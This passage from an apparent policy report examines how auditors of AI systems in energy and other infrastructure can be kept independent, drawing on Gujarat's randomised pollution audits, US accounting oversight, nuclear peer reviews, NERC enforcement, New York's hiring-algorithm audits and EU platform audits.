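The company that runs the disconnection adviser would normally choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and decide a year later whether to hire the same firm again. An unfavourable report, like the sample conclusion on the adviser, makes the winter more expensive for the company and gives it a reason to look for another auditor. This can affect the report even if nobody is corrupt, because auditors can resolve doubtful cases in the client's favour, and a company that is free to choose will tend to keep the firms that do.

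Audited parties nearly always hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that this was true of every market they knew of. The effect on audit reports is hard to measure because researchers have to know what an honest auditor would have found. Duflo and her colleagues addressed this problem for industrial pollution in India by having someone else take the same readings.

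### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier industrial plants to submit a pollution audit every year. The state recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

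The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, they changed the arrangement for a random half of the plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

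The other plants carried on as before, and towards the end of the second year the colleges checked a sample of them too. Their auditors had reported 93 percent of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, and had placed 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19 percent in that band and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

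Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements in the second year, and they reported more pollution in the audits that the central fund paid for, so the fall was not due to better firms joining. Some misreporting continued, as auditors in the scheme still put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

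The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was only slightly over, so an honest report posed little risk to such a plant.

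A few extreme readings also account for much of the average effect. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant.

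Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff have any say in who audits whom, and the plants pay a fixed price. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, along with registration and a code of conduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that the national rules leave gaps in transparency and in who holds authority, which could damage the auditors' credibility.

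### When a false report pays

A simple condition explains why the parts of the Gujarat package need each other. Suppose an auditor knows that the honest report would be unfavourable. Let *B* be the profit from the client's future business if the report is favourable, *q* the probability that someone detects a false report, and *F* the penalty, including the value of a lost accreditation. The false report pays when

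*B* > *qF*

If the future business is worth $50,000 and the penalty is $400,000, the two sides are equal at *q* = 50,000/400,000, or 12.5 percent. Detection has to be likelier than that to deter the auditor. (If detection also costs the auditor the client, the threshold falls to 50,000/450,000, about 11 percent.)

A reputation for being accommodating can make matters much worse, because *B* then includes business from other companies as well. Once *B* exceeds $400,000, even a detection rate *q* of 100 percent is too low.

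Random assignment brings *B* close to zero. The company can neither rehire nor dismiss the auditor, and other companies cannot seek out a lenient one, so even a small risk of detection makes a false report not worth the risk. But the company could still offer a bribe, which would have to exceed *qF*, or $80,000 if *q* is 20 percent. The auditor could also keep the fixed fee and skip the work. If leaving out the replays and interviews saves $60,000, inventing the results is profitable unless *q* exceeds 15 percent. Random assignment alone could therefore leave auditors well paid for invented results. If repeat checks were used alone, the expected penalty would have to exceed everything that a satisfied client is worth to the auditor.

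### From smokestacks to control rooms

The central fund would be easy to adapt to infrastructure. Regulators already decide which costs a network company may recover from its customers, so a regulator could collect the cost of the adviser's audits through bills and pay the auditor directly. A year of auditing and retesting might cost 38 cents per home, whether the company or the regulator pays the auditor.

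Repeat checks are only partly suited to AI audits. A second auditor can rerun a sample of the 300 replays on the same version and the same data, and the adviser should choose exactly the same circuits, which makes for a cleaner comparison than two smoke samples taken ten days apart. Staff tests are harder to repeat, because engineers who have met planted errors once will look for them the next time. Whether the harm score reflects medical need is partly a matter of judgement, so two honest auditors could disagree about it. The value of *q* therefore depends on both how often audits are rechecked and how likely a recheck is to expose a false conclusion. If a recheck exposes a false conclusion half the time, rechecking 20 percent of audits gives a *q* of only 10 percent, which is too low to deter the auditor in the example who hopes to be rehired.

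Desai warns that an AI auditor can also please a client without writing anything false, by accepting a narrow scope. For example, an auditor could test the adviser's load estimates thoroughly, say nothing about the register, and pass every recheck. Whoever assigns the auditor should therefore set a minimum scope, and whoever rechecks the work should ask what the auditor left out.

The main practical obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Far fewer firms understand both machine learning and control rooms, and if only three qualify, the operator can guess which one will be assigned and may already have bought advice from it. Auditors also need weeks to learn how a control room works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation. With a three-year term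 that neither side can end early or renew, auditors would need to prepare only once every three years, and *B* would stay low.

Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up after honest reports because the regulator already punished plants like theirs. The last difference is that no regulator has a comparable record of penalising operators for inaccurate AI. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who appoints and pays them, but much weaker evidence that honest reports would lead operators to repair their AI.

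### Rotation, advice and changing sides

Most countries let companies choose their own auditors and try to limit the resulting conflict of interest, for example by requiring rotation. The EU makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm, normally after ten years at most. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, requires the partner in charge of the audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, had argued for mandatory rotation of auditors.

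Rotation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though they could keep a plant for only three years, probably because a firm that had to give up one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win another. Rotation lowers *B* only for the client that the auditor is about to lose.

Auditors can also earn money by selling advice and other services to the companies they audit. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. American law now bars auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, including the design of financial information systems. A similar rule for the adviser would exclude any firm that helped to choose the product, set the weight on repeated cuts or write the company's AI policy, since that firm would be auditing its own work. The rule would shrink an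 already small pool of auditors, because the few people who can audit such a system are often the ones operators ask to help set it up.

Cooling-off periods limit how soon individuals can move between an auditor and its client. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a member of the audit team generally has to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions between AI companies and their auditors, because auditors may go easy on former colleagues or a future employer. They also recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers. These organisations would gain from a larger market for audits, but would also have to follow the safeguards.

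### Supervising the auditors

*B* may be hard to reduce while clients choose their auditors, so the United States has concentrated on raising *q*. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002, registers the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing these companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms do not control its income. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget and standards.

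PCAOB inspectors review individual audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, these rates are high for an old profession that has been supervised for two decades, and AI auditors are starting with much less agreement about what counts as enough evidence.

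The supervisor also needs to keep its inspection plans secret, because an auditor who knows which files the inspectors will open faces a *q* of nearly zero on all the others. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams.

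Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. For infrastructure, such a body might rerun a few dozen of the adviser's replays and read the auditor's interview notes. It would have to do this often or impose severe penalties. If it reopened 5 percent of audits and recognised half of the false reports it saw, *q* would be 2.5 percent, and the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to outweigh $50,000 of future business.

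### When the checker works for the maker

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer, who have a legal duty to act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing employees did this work for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing gave MCAS considerably more power to move the tail, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A congressional investigation cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure.

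Delegation had existed for decades while flying became very safe, and the FAA could not have examined every component with its own staff. But it failed at Boeing on a feature in which the company had a large commercial stake, once the FAA no longer knew enough to ask the right questions. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who exercises it and created penalties for supervisors who interfere. The EU's self-assessment of infrastructure AI has fewer protections than the system that failed at Boeing, because the supplier's assessors do not act for the public authority.

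There is a good case for relying on an operator's internal auditors, even though they check their own employer. They work on site all year, so they can examine a new version of an AI adviser on the day it arrives, and they may hear that the night shift has stopped reading its explanations. An outside firm that visits once a year would probably miss this. Under professional standards, an outsider should also review internal auditors' work at least every five years. American financial auditors may use that work once they have assessed its quality.

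The incentive condition shows how far that reliance should go. For an internal auditor, *B* is a career, and there is usually no penalty for a soft report. The board can reduce the problem by deciding the chief internal auditor's pay and dismissal itself rather than leaving them to the chief executive. The operator could then use its internal auditors for the frequent tests and have the outside auditor repeat a sample of them, perhaps 30 of the 300 replays, and read the first drafts of the internal reports. This is cheaper than sending outsiders after every release, and it gives internal auditors a reason to be accurate.

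### Three scales of independence

Most rules treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades it from 0 to 3 on three scales, and the lowest of the three is the grade for the whole audit. In the title, "substrate" means the technical components an AI system depends on.

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
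| **Principal:** who controls the auditor | The operators of the system review themselves | Another team in the same organisation | An outside firm that the audited company pays | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
| **Substrate:** what technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Same model, tools and hosting | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, or fixed checks on independently obtained data |
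| **Evidence:** who could have altered the records | The system's own account | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | Signed records with an outside witness | Records from protected hardware that proves which software ran |

The substrate scale matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves. Suppose the audited system and the auditor's AI each miss a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. Both miss it with probability

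*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 10 percent and the misses are unrelated, the chance of two misses is 1 percent. If the correlation between them, *ρ*, is 0.44, the chance is about 5 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive 0.44 from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much information as two independent judges, using the same arithmetic as for replays from one cold spell. The judges scored generated outputs rather than carrying out audits, so the figure is only a rough guide.

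The paper then compares several arrangements in a mathematical model with four kinds of fault. An internal team that uses an AI agent from the audited system's own family, and relies on ordinary logs, reports 5.9 percent of missed faults of two kinds and none of the others. An internal team with different technology and the strongest records reports at least 51.6 percent of every kind. An outside firm that uses the audited company's model family reports only 8.9 percent of three of the four kinds. The researchers chose the main inputs rather than measuring them, and they show that the 5.9 percent could as easily be 2 or 16. They also leave out whatever the human auditors would find by themselves. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages, and it suggests that hiring an outsider helps little if the outsider's tools share the system's blind spots.

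The adviser's audit would get a 1 overall, because its lowest score sets the grade and the supplier's ordinary logs earn only a 1 for evidence. It would get a 2 for its principal, since the company pays the outside firm that does the audit. Its substrate score could reach 3 if the auditor checks the adviser's lists with its own fixed calculations on independently obtained data. The overall grade would rise if the supplier signed each log entry and lodged a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside party. This would probably cost less than having the regulator appoint the auditor, which would not raise the grade.

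A record with a high evidence grade can still be incomplete. The register of medical equipment is incomplete even though nobody has tampered with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a statement of which population it covers and what it excludes. They treat EU law more generously, giving an assessment by a notified body the top grade for its principal, although the supplier normally chooses and pays that body.

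### New rules for AI auditors

Recent rules and proposals for AI auditors mostly concern who may do the work, and let the client choose among qualified auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It builds on an older standard that bars these bodies from certifying a management system on which they have recently advised. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 does not address shared technology or tamper-proof evidence.

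Britain published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It starts with the profession, through a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and work on the information that assurers need from companies. This order is reasonable in a young field, because a regulator needs a pool of auditors before it can assign them randomly, but a code of ethics leaves *B* and *q* roughly unchanged.

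Two California bills from 2025 would give the state a larger role. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to take part, but it would also make them willing to pay more for a lenient certifier. If several licensed bodies compete for clients, the attorney general has to be willing to revoke the licence of one that is too lenient.

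| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old system** | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The regulator, with little follow-up |
| **Gujarat, experiment** | Random draw | Central fund, at a fixed fee | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| **US listed companies** | A committee of the company's board | The company | PCAOB |
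| **ISO/IEC 42006** | The company | The company | Usually a national accreditation body |
| **California AB 1405 (bill)** | No change | No change | State enrolment and public complaints |
| **California SB 813 (as introduced)** | The developer, among licensed bodies | Probably the developer | Attorney general |
| **White House accord, 2026** | The developer | The developer | Not specified |

An industry-run regulator could also appoint and supervise auditors. The American grid already has something close to one in NERC, whose regional organisations send auditors to companies that cannot choose or dismiss them. Such a body starts with money and expertise, but it is vulnerable to capture, where a regulator or auditor serves the interests of those it is meant to check. Public members on its board are one possible guard against this. Even with that weakness, extending NERC's audits to the performance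 of AI would solve the appointment problem for the high-voltage grid faster than building a new profession.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Desai, whose firm would benefit from strict qualifications for auditors, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

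The accord originally set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent board committee should aim to meet by then to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

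Oddly, each company will choose its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor might test. It could still meet the December deadline if it hired the consultancy that is helping to write those standards, agreed on a two-week review and kept the right to end the contract. The task force almost certainly knows of the alternatives, since its chair, Jay Clayton, led the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and so oversaw the PCAOB.

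The developers' contracts with their auditors will matter more than the announcements. An operator whose supplier licenses a model from one of the six should ask whether the developer's board committee or its management chose the auditor, what else the auditor sells to the developer, who set the scope, and whether the developer can end the engagement after a bad finding. The adviser's auditor could use the answers to judge how much weight to give the developer's report. Illinois's SB 315 also lets the developer hire the auditor.

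### Whether state evaluators are independent

A government body that tests AI does not need the company's next contract, so *B* does not arise in its usual form, but the body can still depend on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, including computing power, funding and access to the model. The study examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

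In three joint tests by an international network of state AI institutes, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published record does not show it running a model. A small energy regulator could end up in the same position. If it can test the AI adviser only on the supplier's servers, it may write every question and still be unable to repeat the test when the supplier withdraws access. The regulator needs its own computer and a legal right to a copy of the adviser to test on it.

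State bodies also answer to politicians. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. When the department renamed the centre in 2025, it described the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Even if the centre's staff test models very well, a finding that embarrasses a leading American developer would help foreign regulators make their case, which could give the centre's superiors a reason to discourage such findings.

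The conflict of interest is greater where the state owns the operator. The British government has owned the National Energy System Operator since 2024, but a separate regulator, Ofgem, supervises it. Without that separation, the same minister could be told of a fault in the adviser and have to pay to repair it. Fixed terms for the evaluator's head, funding from a levy and a right to publish without ministerial approval would all help keep the evaluator independent.

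Even a well-protected state evaluator will be small, so it probably should not try to audit every operator itself. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated one reading in five, as one of several measures that together made private auditors far more honest. A public team that can do ten full audits a year might do more good by making unannounced repeat checks on fifty.

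## What is published, what stays secret, and how findings are enforced

The sample conclusion on the disconnection adviser contains a fact that an attacker could use. Engineers accepted 17 of the 24 lists that overstated the load on a circuit, so someone who tampered with the load data could expect the control room to miss it. Residents also need to know from the conclusion that the company is unaware of many people who depend on medical equipment at home, so that those people can register. If the company keeps the whole audit secret, it withholds this information from residents as well as attackers, and nobody outside can judge whether the audit was any good.

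### Secrecy rules for energy infrastructure

American law classes sensitive facts about the grid as "critical energy infrastructure information". FERC, the federal energy regulator, created this category after the September 2001 attacks, and Congress wrote it into statute in 2015. It covers specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that would help someone plan an attack, but not the mere location of a facility. FERC can refuse freedom-of-information requests for this material. A designation lasts up to five years and can be renewed. People with a legitimate need can apply for a copy if they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

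The adviser's map of circuits and hospitals would almost certainly qualify if it were in FERC's files. The finding about unregistered residents should not, because it contains no engineering detail. But both would be in the same audit report, and an official in a hurry will find it easier to withhold the whole report than to review it line by line.

Another American law, from 2002, protects information that companies voluntarily give the government about threats to their infrastructure. Officials may not release it, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Companies share more under these terms, but an injured resident may lose access to useful evidence. In Britain, the Utilities Act 2000 generally makes it an offence for Ofgem's staff to disclose what they learn about a particular business, with exceptions, including one for Ofgem's own regulatory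 work.

Secrecy of this kind tends to extend from technical details to the names of offenders. NERC used to publish its cybersecurity penalties with the company's name removed. In January 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, and journalists soon identified the company as Duke Energy. That August, the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to publish the offender's name, the standards it broke and the size of the penalty, and keep everything else confidential. Many utilities objected. In 2020 the two staffs instead decided to keep penalty filings entirely confidential, so customers can no longer use them to find out whether their own utility broke the rules.

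The staffs feared that an attacker could combine a name with other public facts. That concern is fair while the weakness is still open, but much less convincing two years after the repair. The 2019 proposal would have been the better rule if it had also delayed publication until then.

### Three versions of one audit report

A regulator can require three versions of each report instead of choosing between full publication and full secrecy. The table lists what each version would need to contain for an audit like the adviser's.

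| Version | Must contain | May leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **Full report, for the regulator** | Every finding, the test cases and raw results, software versions and settings, the company's replies, and enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work | Nothing |
| **Confidential version, for vetted public members** | Every finding and its severity, the repair deadline, reasons for any delay, and disagreements between auditor and company | Circuit maps, network addresses, names of staff, step-by-step routes for an attack |
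| **Public statement** | Who chose and paid the auditor, what the audit covered and omitted, the result on each criterion, when the conclusions lapse, the number of open and overdue repairs, and the number of redactions | Details of unrepaired weaknesses that would help an attacker |

Some useful facts about an audit's quality can be published without revealing anything about the network. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors report the share of the most important records that come with a description of their coverage, including whether the observation behind each record was complete. The public statement could include that figure.

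Readers of the middle version know things they are not allowed to tell the people they represent. If they have to stay silent, their presence makes the secrecy look better than it is. They should at least be able to publish one sentence of their own saying whether the public statement fairly summarizes what they read.

Who makes the redactions matters as much as what they remove. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform may remove passages from its published audit that are confidential or would endanger security, but it must send regulators the complete report with its reasons. This is quick, but it leaves the first decision to the party with the most to hide. For infrastructure, the company could propose redactions passage by passage and the regulator could decide, with advice from the national cybersecurity agency. The regulator would not accept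 embarrassment as a reason, and the auditor would confirm that the shortened text does not mislead. Regulators can also want to hide their own failures, so a consumer advocate should be able to appeal to a judge who reads the full report.

Each redaction also needs an end date. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days before they publish. Control-room repairs can take longer, so a regulator may have to grant extensions, but it can publish how many it has granted and how old the oldest one is. An attacker would learn only that the company has an unrepaired weakness, which most attackers already assume.

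If the adviser had met two of the company's five claims, the public statement might read:

> An outside auditor, whom the company chose and paid, examined version 4.2 of the load-shedding adviser in October. The audit did not cover cybersecurity or the internal workings of the language model. Two of the company's five claims held, two failed, and the tests could not settle the fifth. The adviser does not properly account for residents who depend on medical equipment but have not registered. Anyone in this position should register now. Staff could not shed load by hand within the time limit. The company must repair both faults by 1 December. The regulator has withheld one other finding until the company repairs the fault. No repairs are overdue.

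### The nuclear industry's closed reviews

The best case for confidentiality comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, reports to the chief executive and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the reports or the grades, but chief executives have traditionally heard one another's grades at a closed annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer has used them in setting premiums. A bad grade therefore raises a company's premiums and hurts its standing in the industry, even though the public does not see it. Confidentiality also makes staff more candid, since they admit near misses to visiting engineers more readily than they would to the press.

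American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor to fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for these improvements, but nobody can say how much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, became stricter over the same period, and mergers and electricity markets gave owners strong financial reasons to keep reactors running. Outsiders also cannot compare INPO's grades with later events at each plant, because the grades are secret.

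Peer pressure needs the backing of a regulator that can shut a plant down. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did not change. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, however, neither INPO nor the NRC noticed in time that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel. Workers discovered the damage in 2002.

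A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep the reports secret, largely because companies might otherwise stop sharing such material.

Several of the conditions behind INPO's record are missing for infrastructure AI. Nuclear companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a reason to police the others. A bad recommendation from one utility's AI adviser would hardly threaten a water company in another state. INPO also reviews fewer than a hundred reactors of broadly similar design, while the United States has thousands of electric utilities and tens of thousands of water systems. Finally, INPO's secret reviews supplement a public system, in which the NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant and publishes most of their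 findings. Some countries also have local commissions with resident members. Infrastructure AI has no comparable public inspections for a secret review to supplement.

The North American Transmission Forum, a body for the high-voltage grid partly modelled on INPO, has its members review one another in confidence. It could add AI to those reviews quickly, and engineers might tell reviewers things they would not tell a regulator. If these reviews were the only check, customers would have to trust the industry's own account of the results.

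### From finding to repair in NERC's process

A finding does little good until the fault is repaired. NERC's process is a useful model because it continues until the repair has been checked. When one of NERC's regional organisations finds a possible violation, the company submits a mitigation plan that gives the cause, the repair, the steps to prevent a repeat and a completion date. If the work will take more than three months, the plan must include milestones no more than three months apart. The regional organisation accepts or rejects the plan. Once the work is done, the company certifies this and supplies evidence, which the regional organisation checks.

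How a violation is handled depends mainly on the risk to the grid. Most cases are minor, and the regional organisation records them without a penalty once the company has fixed the problem. For serious cases, the regional organisation proposes a penalty, usually in a settlement, and considers the company's record and whether the company reported the violation itself. NERC then files a notice with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. If a danger is imminent, NERC or the regional organisation can order immediate action without waiting for this process.

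If a regulator applied the same steps to the adviser's harm score, the company would have until 1 December to obtain totals from the health service, contact households on the worst-affected circuits and correct the scores. The auditor would then retest on circuits that the first audit had not sampled, because the company might otherwise correct the scores only for circuits it knew the auditor had seen.

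The penalty for delay does not have to be large. If the repair costs $600,000 and the company can earn 8 percent a year on its money, putting the work off saves $48,000 a year, or about $130 a day. A fine of $1,000 a day is more than enough to remove that advantage. But a company that never does the work and is never retested saves the full $600,000, so retesting does more to get the repair made than a higher fine would.

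Another weakness of fines in this sector is that a city-owned utility has no shareholders to pay them, so the money comes from its customers or taxpayers. When Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million in a settlement over a 2008 blackout, $5 million of that went to improving the reliability of the grid. A regulator could partly solve the problem for public utilities in a similar way, by letting them spend a penalty on overdue repairs that they would not otherwise have paid for.

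### Why switching off is a weak threat

A regulator can close a restaurant that fails a hygiene inspection because its customers can eat elsewhere. Closing a city's only electricity network would do far more harm than most of the faults the regulator wanted to punish, and the company knows this. People can live without online platforms, yet EU law still sets a very high threshold for banning them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The platform must essentially have refused to remove illegal content, and the safeguards include a court.

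Suspending only the AI is a more believable threat, but it depends on staff being able to work without it. The night shift failed its manual drill, so suspending the adviser in November might have left residents less safe than keeping a flawed one. A company that lets its manual skills decay makes its AI harder to suspend, perhaps unintentionally. The regulator should therefore enforce the manual drill first and treat a failed drill as a serious violation in itself.

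Short of suspension, the regulator can also require a second engineer to check each list against the substation readings, freeze the software at the last audited version, or forbid new uses until the company completes its repairs. These restrictions take up staff time and inconvenience the company, but the power stays on. If a company persistently fails, the law can allow its managers to be replaced while the service continues. In England and Wales, a court can put a water company that seriously breaches its main duties under a special administrator, who runs it temporarily.

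### New York City's hiring law

Few places have legally required audits of algorithms for long enough to produce results. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify applicants. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

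The audits rely on one statistic, the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides the share of a group that the software selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

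For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits on employers' websites as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only software that "substantially" assists a decision and lets employers judge whether theirs does. They called this null compliance. When they asked employers directly, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

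Only nine of the 386 ratios in those reports were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining was often rational, because a bad result could attract a federal investigation or a lawsuit, while the city was unlikely to notice a missing audit.

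The tools did worse in a larger collection of audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough for the audit to count. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40/150 and the ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. Under assumptions this extreme, 70 percent of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known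 ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Some audits did not use real applicants at all, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

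Timko and Schmidt of DCI, which sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The department refused to look for violations before receiving complaints, to study why it received so few, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. A complaint-based system suits this law badly because applicants rejected by software seldom know that the software exists.

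Under the EU's AI Act, an authority could find no declaration for an anomaly detector in a control room and not know whether the supplier broke the law or classed the product as an optimiser, which would not need one. This problem is known as null compliance, and New York State's inventory of utility AI avoids it.

### Annual audits of large platforms

The DSA requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The companies must publish the audit along with a response to its recommendations, and explain any they reject. The public version of the audit from X (2025) runs to 86 pages and includes an appendix on the auditor's test procedures and their results.

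Auditors did find breaches. In 2024, all 19 audits except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 of 21 published audits had a negative overall opinion, which a single failed obligation is enough to cause. KPMG (2026) counted conclusions by obligation and found that negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent and positive ones rose from 72 to 79 percent. Platforms may have improved, but KPMG audits some of them itself, and the figures measure auditors' opinions, which depend on the quality of their tests.

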